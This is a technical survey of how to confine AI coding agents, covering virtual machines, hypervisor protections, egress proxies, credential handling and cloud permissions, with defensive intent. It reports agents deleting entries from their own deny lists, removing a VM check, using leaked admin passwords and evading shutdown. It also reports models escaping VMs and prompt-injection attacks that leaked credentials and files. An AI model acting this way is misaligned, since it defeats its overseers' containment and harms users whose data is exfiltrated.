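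The agents did alter the limits within their reach, though nobody had told them to. Their own code contained a list of addresses they were not to contact, and agents sometimes found the list and removed an address they were about to contact. The host's rules still applied, and the researchers observed no breach. Agents also deleted a check in their code that confirmed they were in a virtual machine, because a fault in the check stopped some agents from starting.

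In one run, the researchers accidentally left the administrator passwords for the test machines in the agents' files. The agents found and used them, but the passwords didn't work on the hosts or on anything that enforced containment, so the mistake had no effect outside the test network. When the researchers then stopped the agents by hand, they missed one, which kept using the passwords. Shutting down the virtual machines from the host would not have required them to find every process.

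A later review found a gap in the firewall. One rule identified traffic from the guests by its source address, which the sender writes into each packet. A root process in a guest could not change the rule, but it could get past it by forging the address. Replies would have gone elsewhere, so an agent could not have held an ordinary connection, but it could have sent one-way messages to a few services on the host. The researchers rated the severity as low and recommended identifying traffic by the virtual network interface it arrives on, which the host controls.

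This is good evidence that limits on the host hold when an agent becomes root in a guest and edits its own rules. It is much weaker evidence about the hypervisor's own security, because the agents had shown they could attack applications and operating systems, not hypervisors. The researchers used QEMU and did not claim that their machines were as hardened as a cloud provider's. Five of the 33 test machines also had direct access to a GPU, which further weakened the boundary.

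### Protecting the guest's own kernel

A team may still want a mandatory policy inside the guest, for example to keep the agent's commands away from other programs there. The hypervisor can help protect that policy from an attack on the guest's kernel by blocking certain changes to the kernel's memory.

*SecVisor* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2007) describes a small hypervisor that lets only user-approved code run in kernel mode. The hypervisor controls which pages of memory the processor may write to and which it may execute. When the processor enters the kernel, SecVisor makes the approved kernel code executable and everything else non-executable, and it reverses this when the processor returns to an ordinary program. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel therefore can't overwrite approved code or run unapproved code in kernel mode.

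Linux needed small changes to the code that starts the kernel and the code that loads and unloads modules to work with SecVisor. The part of SecVisor that runs after start-up was about 1,100 lines long, according to Seshadri and colleagues, so a person could realistically examine all of it.

SecVisor protects code, but SELinux's rules and labels are data, which an attacker might change without adding any code. *Hypervisor-Based Active Data Protection for Integrity and Confidentiality of Dynamically Allocated Memory* (2018) reports a similar gap in Windows, whose built-in features protected the code of kernel modules but not the memory that third-party drivers allocated for their data.

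A hypervisor can protect data that is not supposed to change. *On the effectiveness of virtualization-based security* (2014) describes a system called Hello Rootkitty, in which a trusted module lists such data while the guest starts and sends the list to the hypervisor. The hypervisor then checks the data whenever the guest's kernel writes to one of the processor's control registers, which happens often. The module finishes before an attacker could reach it, and the guest cannot reach the list.

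This method would work for the build agent's rules if the policy were fixed. It would not work for process labels or SELinux's cache of decisions, because the kernel changes them constantly in normal use and the hypervisor could not easily distinguish a legitimate change from an attacker's. Because the checks are periodic, altered rules could also apply for a short time before the next check.

Another approach moves sensitive work out of the exposed kernel. *Neverland* (2019) describes how Windows 10 can verify drivers, enforce the kernel's integrity and manage credentials in a virtual machine isolated from the main system. An attacker who controls the ordinary Windows kernel still can't write to that machine's memory. Microsoft's commitment to protect the Secure Kernel even from administrators depends on this kind of separation.

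Developers have been working on equivalents for Linux. According to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity (Heki) for KVM* (2023), Linux's existing mechanisms for protecting its kernel run at the same privilege level as the flaws they guard against. Heki moves some of these mechanisms into KVM. The guest's kernel requests restrictions on itself, and the hypervisor enforces them.

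The second version of the patches, *Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity* (2023), adds three main features to KVM. One lets the hypervisor restrict access to chosen pages of the guest's memory. Another uses mode-based execute control, a processor feature that lets a page be executable for ordinary programs but not for the kernel, so the hypervisor doesn't have to switch permissions at every entry to the kernel as SecVisor did. The third pins control registers, which turn some of the processor's protections on and off, so that even the guest's kernel can't disable those protections.

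Heki does not yet give Linux what Windows has. Salaün (2024), in *Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity*, cut the third version from 19 patches to five, leaving only control-register pinning, and posted it as a request for comments. Heki is a proof of concept, according to its project page. It is part of a wider effort, Linux Virtualization Based Security, which aims to provide one set of kernel protections that KVM, Microsoft's Hyper-V and other hypervisors can support. On Hyper-V, developers have demonstrated a separate secure kernel for Linux that responds when the main kernel tries to write to protected memory. A team that uses KVM with an ordinary Linux distribution should not assume it has any of these protections.

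### The Guillotine proposal

Cowork and Docker's sandboxes confine the commands that an agent runs, but the model usually runs outside them, on its provider's servers. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes confining the model itself, and assumes that a very capable model might study the hypervisor to escape from it.

In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest and the hypervisor take turns on the same processor cores, so the hypervisor's work may leave revealing traces in the processor's caches. Guillotine would give each its own cores and memory. The model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, so the design would not need second-level address translation to keep the two apart. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, examine and change its memory, or cut its power.

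The model would have no direct access to networks, disks or GPUs. To use one, it would write a request into shared memory and signal a hypervisor core, which would examine the request and operate the device itself. Each channel, or port, would cover one device, and the hypervisor could record everything that passed through the port. Guillotine would also stop the model's cores from creating new executable code. A coding agent has to compile and run programs, so it would have to do that on another machine through a port, and that machine would need its own limits.

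Mickens and colleagues add physical cut-offs for cases where these defences fail. They define six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under supervision |
| Probation | Guillotine restricts inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
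| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so people must replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware |

Five of seven administrators would have to agree to move the system to a looser level, but three could tighten it. The hypervisor could also tighten the level but never loosen it. If the hypervisor lost contact with the administrators' control console, the system would go offline.

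Guillotine is a design, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype. It would need new processors, a formally verified hypervisor, and laws requiring dangerous models to run on it. Some of the pieces exist separately. Researchers have proved mathematically that certain small kernels and hypervisors are free of particular kinds of error, and Apple already uses a similar method to stop changes to its kernel's code.

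Deciding when to use the cut-offs may be the hardest part. Guillotine relies on a detector to recognise misbehaviour by the model, and the proposal treats this detector as a black box even though it is part of the trusted computing base. If the detector misjudged the model, the separate cores would still confine the model, but the detector might not trigger a higher level when one was needed. A detector that was itself a large model would also be far too big to meet Anderson's third requirement.

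### Flaws in the hypervisor

A virtual machine contains an agent only while the agent has no working exploit for the host code it can reach. In August 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a cyber-capable model escaped an ordinary QEMU/KVM machine three times but did not escape Firecracker.

A team can reduce the risk by attaching only the devices an agent needs and by confining the monitor on the host, as Firecracker's jailer does. The team also has to install updates quickly on both the host and the guest. Amazon updates its Firecracker servers by replacing the whole system image on each one, then checking that every server has the new version.

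These measures make an escape less likely but do not limit what happens after one. An agent that took control of the host could change the firewall, the proxy and the hypervisor's settings, and read any credentials stored there. A network rule or a key on another machine would still be out of its reach, unless something on the host gave it access to that machine.

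## Limits on network access and credentials enforced from another machine

A virtual machine keeps an agent away from the host's files, but the agent usually still needs connections to other machines and credentials for them. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been running in a microVM with the same token and an open connection, the cloud provider would have accepted the same delete request.

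In July 2026, Red Hat tested this gap on three copies of a coding agent. One ran in a virtual machine, another in NVIDIA's OpenShell, and the third in OpenShell inside a virtual machine. The testers tried to send data to an outside server by running the command directly, so the model could not refuse. They also ran an exploit for a Linux kernel flaw.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
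|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | data leaked | blocked | blocked |
| Kernel exploit | blocked | host compromised | blocked |

Red Hat sells the virtual machine product and chose one attack to suit each gap. The test shows that the two limits cover different attacks, but it gives little evidence of how well either would stop an attacker trying to get past it.

The version of OpenShell that Red Hat described also ran its egress proxy on the same kernel as the agent, so a kernel exploit could have corrupted the proxy too. A limit on connections is safer on a machine where the agent has no account. For an agent in a guest VM, that machine could be the host, or a separate server that would still enforce the limit if the agent took over the host.

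### One request from the build agent

Suppose the build agent has finished a change in its microVM and submits it to the code repository. The team runs an egress proxy outside the guest with these rules:

| Destination | Program that may connect | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | package installer | read |
| Code repository | repository tool | read the team's project, submit a proposal to it |
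| Anything else | none | none |

The request goes through six steps.

1. The repository tool writes the request, with a placeholder where the access token belongs.
2. The request leaves the guest and goes to the proxy, which is the only way out.
3. The proxy looks for a rule that covers the destination and refuses the request if there is none.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and checks what it asks the repository to do.
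5. The proxy fetches the real token from a store outside the guest and puts it in place of the placeholder.
6. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on. The reply comes back through the proxy, and the token never enters the guest.

Docker's *Architecture* describes the same sequence for its sandboxes, except that its policy check covers only the destination. OpenShell can check the content too.

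The second step works only if the guest has no other route. In Docker's sandboxes, all outgoing TCP connections (which carry web and most other traffic) go through a proxy on the host. Docker's *Default security posture* adds that UDP, the main alternative, is off by default and that the network policy also applies to name lookups. When OpenShell uses virtual machines, it gives the guest no network device, only a private channel to the supervisor that runs the proxy. A program in the guest that ignores its proxy settings therefore can't connect to anything.

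Tools can still give an agent a route that bypasses the network proxy. Docker's sandboxes reach MCP servers through a gateway with its own policy checks, so restricting only the proxy does not restrict what those servers do.

### Checking the destination and the content

The rules in the third step deny by default, so the team lists only what the agent needs. Docker's *Local policy* offers three presets. "Open" allows everything, and "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the model provider. "Balanced" denies by default but allows a list of AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Docker warns that some default entries, such as `*.googleapis.com`, cover far more than AI services. University of Cambridge guidance suggests that developers start with Balanced and widen access deliberately. The build agent needs only two destinations, so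 Locked Down would be a better start for its team.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a narrower check, which allows a connection only if the host name, the port and the program making the connection match OpenShell's rules. OpenShell records a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved program the first time it runs, and blocks the connection if the program's file later changes. This stops an agent from replacing an approved program after its first use, but if the agent replaces the file before then, OpenShell will approve the replacement. The agent can also run the approved program itself, so this check mostly limits other software in the sandbox.

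A permitted domain name could also lead to an unexpected address, because whoever controls the domain chooses the numeric address it points to. OpenShell looks up the address and rejects internal destinations that the policy doesn't declare. It blocks some addresses regardless of the policy, including that of the cloud metadata service, which can provide credentials.

For the fourth step, the proxy has to read a web request that encryption normally hides from everything between the two ends. OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes programs there trust it. The proxy can then present itself as the repository, read the request, and open its own encrypted connection to the real repository. The team's rules can specify the request's method and path, which identify the operation for many services. In an example from NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, one rule lets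 a program only read from GitHub, and an added rule lets it create issues in projects.

These checks require some care to set up:

- If a destination has no request rules, OpenShell allows any request to it.
- By default, the request rules only log violations and still forward the traffic. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find mistakes in the rules, but the team must then switch them to "enforce".
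- Some services accept every operation at the same path and put the difference between reading and deleting in the body of the request. OpenShell can read the body for GraphQL, a common format of this kind, if the team turns that on.

Content rules still can't stop every leak. Even a request to read something can carry data in its address, and an agent with permission to submit code can put almost anything in that code.

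### Credentials added after the request leaves

In the fifth step, the proxy ties each credential to particular destinations. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy matches a request to a known service, finds that service's credential on the host, and writes it into the request. It adds a GitHub token only to requests for GitHub's domains. OpenShell can also restrict a credential to certain ports and paths. If a web page tricked the build agent into sending everything in its environment to a stranger, and the connection went through, the stranger would receive the placeholder instead of the credential.

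This protects the credential from theft but not from misuse. The proxy will add the token to a request from any program in the guest to the repository, so an agent could mistakenly delete a project without seeing the token. The damage it can do depends on the token's permissions and the proxy's request rules.

Sometimes a real credential enters the guest. A user may set one by hand, or log in from inside the sandbox with an agent whose login Docker can't manage. Some add-ons have Docker pass the real token through. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is harder to handle because programs sign each request with a secret key instead of sending the key, so the proxy can't simply replace a placeholder. According to unofficial notes in webdevkb's *Docker Sandbox (SBX)*, Docker passes a temporary access key, typically valid for 15 minutes, into the sandbox and keeps the means of renewing it on the host.

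A thief can use a short-lived token only until it expires. Temporary AWS credentials last an hour by default and 12 hours at most, according to Open Exam Prep's study guide *8.1 Advanced IAM*. Anthropic gives Cowork's virtual machine a token with reduced rights for each session and can cancel that token without affecting the user's own.

Expiry doesn't help much against fast damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a 15-minute token lasts 100 times as long. Replacing a credential may also take time to work. When Docker's proxy fetches secrets from a password manager or another tool, it caches them for 55 minutes by default, though users can set it to fetch them for every request.

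### Two leaks at Anthropic

An exercise with Anthropic's coding agent began with an email asking an employee to run a ready-made prompt. The prompt told the agent to encode cloud credentials before sending them out, and the agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given these instructions would have done the same. The 25 runs all used one prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked once an employee had run it. It doesn't show how often employees fall for such emails.

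Two limits on the environment would have stopped the leak whatever the model did: keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them, and denying network connections by default. The build agent's proxy has no rule allowing connections to a stranger's server, so it would refuse the one in the third step.

Default denial did not stop the other leak, in which hidden instructions in a file led Cowork's agent to send out a user's files. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so its proxy allowed traffic to api.anthropic.com. The file with the instructions also contained an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent used that key to upload the user's files to the account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowed list.

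Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations and concluded that it should have treated each entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain allows every function that anyone can reach there. If D is the set of allowed domains and F(d) is everything a request to domain d can do, a list of domains grants:

⋃ F(d), for every d in D

F(d) includes what the agent can do with other people's keys. If the repository's site let anyone host a project and the build agent's proxy checked only the domain, an attacker could give the agent a key to the attacker's own project and have the agent copy the team's code there. The rule in the team's table blocks this because it permits proposals only to the team's project.

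A defender who reviews the logs afterwards may miss such a leak. Anthropic points out that when misleading text leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. The check therefore has to happen before the request leaves.

### A proxy inside the guest

Anthropic fixed the second leak with another proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's interface and passes only those carrying the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would let the agent have Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

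Anthropic put the proxy in the guest because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program, and the attacker's key is valid for a real account. In the guest, the proxy handles only that machine's traffic and should accept only one token.

However, an agent with root in the guest could stop the proxy or change its rules. Even if a filter outside the guest still limited the agent to approved domains, api.anthropic.com is one of them, so the attacker's key would work again and the original leak would reopen. An agent without root would first have to find a flaw in the guest, so the fix still protects against an agent that merely follows instructions in a file.

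Anthropic's explanation compares the guest only with Anthropic's servers. The host could also do the check, because it controls the virtual network connection and can identify which guest sent a request. Docker's proxy runs on the host and overwrites the credential header. If an agent in Docker's sandbox put an attacker's key in that header, the proxy should replace it with the user's key, and any uploaded files would go to the user's account. Docker doesn't present this as a defence against such leaks, and overwriting the header wouldn't prevent them if the service also accepted a key elsewhere in the request.

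| Where the check runs | How it can identify the sender | What an agent needs to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | by program and session | root in the guest |
| Host | by virtual machine | control of the host |
| Separate server | by the host's address, or a token the host adds | control of that server |
| Service provider | by the account the key belongs to | control of the provider's systems |

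Docker's proxy can pass web traffic on to a second proxy on another machine, such as a company's own, though Docker still calls this feature experimental. If the agent escaped to the host, it could change the first proxy but not the second. For the second proxy's limits to hold, the company's network would also have to block the host's other routes out. Docker can't send non-web traffic through a second proxy. An organisation can also set Docker's network rules centrally, and those override rules on a developer's machine.

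The proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed, while the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor it used proved dependable. Anthropic's explanation is that attackers have paid far more attention to widely used components than to anything one company writes for itself. A proxy also has to read whatever the agent sends, so the agent may be able to exploit a flaw in it.

The same is true of the other services an agent may use. In the Hugging Face incident, agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into that AI hosting company's systems. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident says that denying the agents direct internet access was insufficient because shared services could provide an indirect way out. The build agent's team should therefore extend its trace to the package registry and the repository, and ask what each can contact and who could alter it.

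### Limits on a cloud account

The proxy controls which requests leave, but the service that receives them determines what a credential permits. Suppose the build agent also uploads test builds to AWS. The team gives it a role, which is an AWS identity with its own permissions. AWS checks every request against those permissions on its own servers, where the agent has no account.

Three kinds of policy set the agent's rights there:

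- An identity-based policy, attached to the role, grants permissions.
- A permissions boundary, also attached to the role, sets the most that identity-based policies can grant it.
- A service control policy sets the most that anyone in a whole AWS account can do. An organisation with several accounts manages it centrally.

Boundaries and service control policies never grant anything by themselves, as Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* notes. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the rule that a role's effective permissions are the intersection of its identity-based policy and its boundary. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* extends the intersection to service control policies. It also includes resource control policies, which limit access to an organisation's resources and which this example leaves out. If I, B and S are the sets of actions that the identity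 policy, the boundary and the service control policy allow, then:

effective rights = I ∩ B ∩ S

Suppose somebody copied the build agent's identity policy from an old deployment script that had far too many permissions.

| Action | Identity policy (I) | Boundary (B) | Service control policy (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a test build | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Start a test server | no | yes | yes | refused |
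| Read production credentials | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Remove a role's boundary | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Delete backups | yes | yes | no | refused |

Only the first action is in all three sets. The second shows that a boundary limits permissions but doesn't grant them. In the last row, the boundary also contains a mistake, but the service control policy still protects the backups. A limit of this kind at PocketOS's provider would have blocked the deletion however broad the token's permissions were.

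The team can narrow the role's permissions further for a single task. When a program takes on the role, it can supply a session policy, and AWS then allows only what both the policy and the role permit. The agent must not be able to modify the program that requests the session, or the agent could request a session without the restriction.

Docker adds together the allow rules from every network policy that applies, and only an explicit deny rule removes access. If a team selects both Open and Balanced, Balanced's shorter list doesn't narrow Open's, so Docker allows every destination that no rule explicitly denies. Unlike an AWS boundary, which can only narrow an agent's rights or leave them unchanged, a second allow list in Docker can widen them.

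The AWS rule has exceptions. A resource such as a storage folder can have its own policy that names who may use it, and a boundary only sometimes limits permissions granted this way. An explicit deny is safer for anything the agent must never do, because it overrides any policy that allows the action. Service control policies also don't apply to the organisation's management account, so the team shouldn't run the agent there.

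### Cloud permissions that lead to others

Some cloud permissions let their holder gain further permissions, much as some Linux capabilities let a process gain root. A role that can edit its own policy can give itself new permissions. A role that can create other roles may be able to create a stronger one and use it. A role that can attach a strong role to a server may get the strong role's permissions by running code on that server.

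The right to remove a boundary works the same way. If the boundary in the table had mistakenly allowed that action, the agent could have removed the boundary from its own role. Its rights would then have grown from I ∩ B ∩ S to I ∩ S, which includes the production credentials. The backups would still have been safe, because changing the service control policy requires rights in the organisation's management account. The agent has none there, and even full control of its own AWS account wouldn't provide them.

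The trace should therefore include the service control policy as an enforcing part, along with the login of whoever manages it. The policy normally applies to everyone in the account, so a team whose developers need to delete old backups might put the agent in a separate account.

AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes a tool that shows which actions a set of policies would allow. The tool can include a boundary and service control policies, but it can't simulate resource-based policies for roles. Because the build agent uses a role, the team would have to check by hand whether the policy on any storage folder or other resource gives the agent access the simulator doesn't show.

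## Choosing and combining the layers

The more separate a limit is from the agent, the harder it is for the agent to change, but separation adds expense and reduces speed and visibility. A team therefore needs to know the least separate domain that would still stop its own agent from changing the limit.

The choice of layers depends on what the agent might be able to do. The team can't rely on limits enforced in any part of the system the agent could take over. To use the table below, the team finds the row for the most serious agent ability it can't rule out. It then uses at least the domain in that row and makes the additions listed there and in every row above.

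| What the agent might do | Least separate domain that still holds | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|
| Make mistakes | The kernel that runs the agent, if the agent has its own account and a sandbox | Tokens with narrow permissions, and backups those tokens can't delete |
| Follow planted instructions | The same kernel, with a fixed policy outside the agent's write reach | A proxy that checks destinations and requests, and credentials kept outside the sandbox |
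| Become root in its own system | The same kernel, if a mandatory policy confines root | Rules against changing the policy, the labels or the kernel, and a place outside for any check that root could stop |
| Exploit the kernel that runs it | A hypervisor | A private copy of the workspace, few devices, and a proxy on the host |
| Exploit the hypervisor | Another machine, or the service provider | A host with no other work or valuable credentials on it, a firewall beyond that host, and limits on each credential at the provider |

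gVisor may also hold against a kernel exploit, since the agent would have to break the Sentry first.

Every agent belongs at least in the first row. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. Some teams guard against planted instructions with a list of forbidden commands, which is a poor substitute for a kernel policy. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, which used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and a sandbox to test the bypasses. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

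It is harder to decide whether an agent might exploit a kernel. In SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark also in Rashidi's survey, researchers planted known kinds of weakness in containers, including kernel flaws, and capable models found and exploited them. A planted weakness is easier to exploit than an unknown one in an up-to-date kernel. But the team also has to consider the code an agent downloads, since even a model that can't write an exploit can install a package that contains one. Because a cyber-capable model escaped QEMU in Trail of Bits' tests, a team running such a model can't dismiss the last row either.

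After choosing, the team should run the trace again. A shared folder or a stored login can lead across any of these boundaries.

### Five sandbox products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run code for AI agents. Three use microVMs: E2B runs on Firecracker, Arrakis on a monitor called Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox on one called libkrun. The others are gVisor and Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. The study looks at six properties of each engine, the component that does the isolating:

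- how much of the host's kernel it exposes
- how many details of the host a program inside can read
- which further Linux protections the operator can add
- how many security flaws the public record shows
- how quickly fixes reach the product
- how much public fuzzing (automatic testing with malformed input) it receives

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the products with default settings on one Linux server, and took their data on flaws, fixes and fuzzing from public records. These are some of their results as of May 2026.

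| Product | Engine class | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Escape flaws published in two years | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (self-hosted) | microVM | 7 | 0 | 2 | unchanged for 399 days |
| Arrakis | microVM | 12 | 1 | 1 | unchanged for 471 days |
| microsandbox | microVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | updated every 1 to 3 months |
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 0 | current |
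| Daytona | container | 11 | 10 | 4 | current |

They conclude that the three classes of engine differ clearly on every architectural measure, while products within a class do not. The leaks fit this conclusion well, but the reachable features, which are parts of the kernel that past exploits used, fit it badly because two of the microVM products do no better than the container. These feature counts can mislead, because whether an exploit works depends partly on the kernel inside the sandbox, and a microVM guest has its own kernel. The equal scores of microsandbox and Daytona therefore don't mean that their hosts are equally exposed.

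The strongest evidence for a difference between classes is the number of flaws in the kernel itself. Public databases recorded about 3,500 for Linux over the two years, compared with 11 for all the engines combined. Any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger exposes the host if the program runs in a container, but usually only the guest if it runs in a microVM.

A small attack surface doesn't guarantee few flaws. Firecracker's filter allows 55 system calls, the shortest list the study could read. gVisor's allows 84, and Daytona has no filter. Yet Firecracker's first two escape-class flaws in the study's two-year window came in 2026. One was in its device code and the other in the jailer, the program meant to contain a breakout. Nobody had published a complete escape using the device code flaw.

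Whether known flaws are patched depends much more on the product than on the engine it uses. The developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released fixes on the day they announced the flaws, but Arrakis had skipped 12 releases and was missing fixes for two serious flaws. E2B's default version had lacked a fix for at least 44 days, and outsiders can't tell which version its hosted service runs. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation, was up to date, but it started its containers in a privileged mode that switched off several protections. Operators would have to change Daytona's code to add five of the seven protections the study considered.

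Microsandbox's engine has no published flaws, but it also has no public fuzzing and no published academic study, so the zero doesn't show that it is safe. Perhaps nobody has looked hard. Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results, though companies may test the others privately.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. By their thresholds, only gVisor resists escape without reservations, and no product passes on all four of escape, leaks, added protections and patching. They ran no exploits, so they based these judgements on design and history. They also left out side channels, hostile customers sharing a machine, network rules and the handling of secrets. The study can therefore help a team choose an engine, but not the proxy or the credential limits around it. The version figures will date quickly, so a team should check them again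 before choosing.

### Costs in time, memory and visibility

In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command and Docker added about a quarter of a second. They also list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but describe no measurements for either. Fedora Magazine's guide to running coding agents in libkrun microVMs puts the delay at hundreds of milliseconds. Hosted machines can take longer. The chief executive of the hosting company Fly.io says its Firecracker-based machines for agents come online in one to twelve seconds, according to Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers*.

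How much this matters depends on how often the team starts a sandbox. If starting one takes s seconds and it then runs n commands, the cost per command is:

s / n

Suppose an agent runs 30 commands a minute for ten minutes, so n is 300. Starting a new Docker container for every command would add about 80 seconds, and using Sandlock would add about 1.5 seconds. A microVM that takes one second to start and stays up for the whole session adds one second. If it takes twelve seconds to start, it adds 40 milliseconds per command. But the commands then share a microVM, so a harmful file left by one can affect the next.

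A microVM also needs memory for its own kernel and programs. With default settings, the guests in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study had about 0.5 gigabytes in E2B and microsandbox and 19 gigabytes in Arrakis. Fedora Magazine warns that a coding agent may run out of memory with libkrun's defaults, and its example for Claude Code sets 4 gigabytes and four processors. Ten such guests could use up to 40 gigabytes.

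After startup, the slowdown depends on the workload. Wang and Zheng found that a Redis database in Docker handled about 76% as many requests as without a sandbox. Docker added no delay to small network messages, but Sandlock's supervisor did. They did not run these tests on gVisor or Firecracker, though they say gVisor slows system calls and can cause trouble for build tools. For example, it rejects io_uring, an interface that some programs use for fast file access. None of these tests timed file access on its own, so a team whose builds open thousands of small files should time a build in each arrangement.

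Benchmarks also don't measure how much harder isolation makes it to monitor an agent. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to that software as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. An agent with root in the guest might also alter any log kept there, so records kept by the host and the proxy are better evidence of what it did.

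Every extra layer can also fail, as when a failed boot stopped the whole of Cowork.

Direct access to a GPU also weakens the boundary, so a team whose agent needs one could run the GPU work in a separate service and keep the device out of the agent's guest.

### Fine-grained policy or a separate kernel

Wang and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs are a poor fit for coding agents. Both were designed for services that start once and run for a long time, whereas an agent may need to run a Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Containers also need images that somebody has to maintain, and Firecracker microVMs need access to the processor's virtualization features. Their more important objection is that the right limit changes during a task, for example between installing packages and running the tests.

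Others hold that a control is not separate enough if it shares a kernel with the agent. Fedora Magazine compares running an unattended agent to running untrusted code. It cites recent kernel flaws that let ordinary users become root as a sign that containers are not a sufficient boundary. It recommends microVMs, though it cautions that they are also imperfect. For software that might be dangerous, it suggests a full virtual machine or a cloud machine.

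A full virtual machine is not automatically safer, as the escapes from QEMU show. A cloud machine has a clearer advantage, because an escape from it would not reach the developer's own computer.

The two sides assume different agents. Wang and Zheng exclude attacks on the kernel, while Fedora Magazine addresses code that might attack it. A fine-grained policy often protects more than a separate kernel does when an agent only makes mistakes or follows planted instructions. PocketOS, for example, needed a rule against delete requests, not a separate kernel. The separate kernel matters more against a kernel exploit.

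No experiment has settled whether isolation or access control stops more attacks overall. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test the two kinds of design on the same benchmark.

Anthropic uses both approaches, depending on the product. Code from its claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor on the company's servers. Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers, uses a lighter operating-system sandbox that allows writes only in the workspace and denies network access by default. This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cowork uses a virtual machine.

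A team can also put a fine-grained policy inside a microVM. Sandlock needs no root privileges, but it requires Linux 6.12 or later, and E2B's guest kernel in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study was version 6.1. An agent with root in the guest could also stop Sandlock's supervisor. The inner policy would therefore help against mistakes and planted instructions, but the hypervisor and the host's proxy would have to stop anything worse without its help.

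### What platforms offer

Microsoft Execution Containers let developers state an agent's limits once and have Windows enforce them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* describes two kinds of isolation in the early preview. Process isolation restricts the files and network connections that an agent's code can use, and GitHub's command-line coding agent already relies on it. Session isolation gives the agent its own identity and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard.

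As of July 2026, Microsoft planned to add microVMs for sensitive data and untrusted code but had not yet done so. The preview is therefore better suited to agents that make mistakes or follow planted instructions than to agents that might exploit the kernel.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that Amazon's Nitro Sandboxes give a separate Firecracker microVM and kernel to each container group, task or other workload that opts in. On Amazon's managed service for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, opting in takes one line of configuration. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) gives the launch date as 9 November 2026. A confidential mode releases encryption keys only after a check of the running code.

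Amazon doesn't charge extra, but its documentation lists several restrictions, according to InfoQ. A sandbox can't access a GPU directly, and a server can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. On servers whose processor cores each run two threads, customers get half the compute, so they could need about twice the capacity for the same work.

Amazon is also working on the hypervisor beneath its cloud servers. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes how this work uses formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets a specification. The project is separate from Nitro Sandboxes, and its proofs may not cover Firecracker.

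Other services supply the surrounding layers. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes adding credentials at the network layer, so the agent never holds them. A design from AWS Labs' *agent sandbox* combines gVisor with lists of approved destinations and separate network rules for each customer.

In December 2026 Amazon announced Greenlight, a service that enforces an agent's rules outside the environment where the agent runs. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, it can derive those rules from a company's business processes, its security policies and the agents' previous behaviour. If an agent's previous behaviour can shape its rules, the agent has some control over them, so somebody should review them before they take effect.

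### Layers for the build agent

Because the build agent installs strangers' code, its team chooses a hypervisor and adds the lower-overhead protections from the last row of the decision table. The agent also needs a complete Linux system for its installer tests and containers, which favours a microVM over gVisor.

| Part of the ceiling | Where the team enforces it | What the agent would have to control to remove it |
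|---|---|---|
| No access to the host's files or its own policy | Hypervisor, with a private copy of the workspace | The host |
| Only approved requests to the registry and repository | Proxy on the host | The host |
| No connections to other destinations | Firewall on another machine | The firewall |
| Only proposals to the repository, never direct changes | The token's permissions at the repository service | The repository service |
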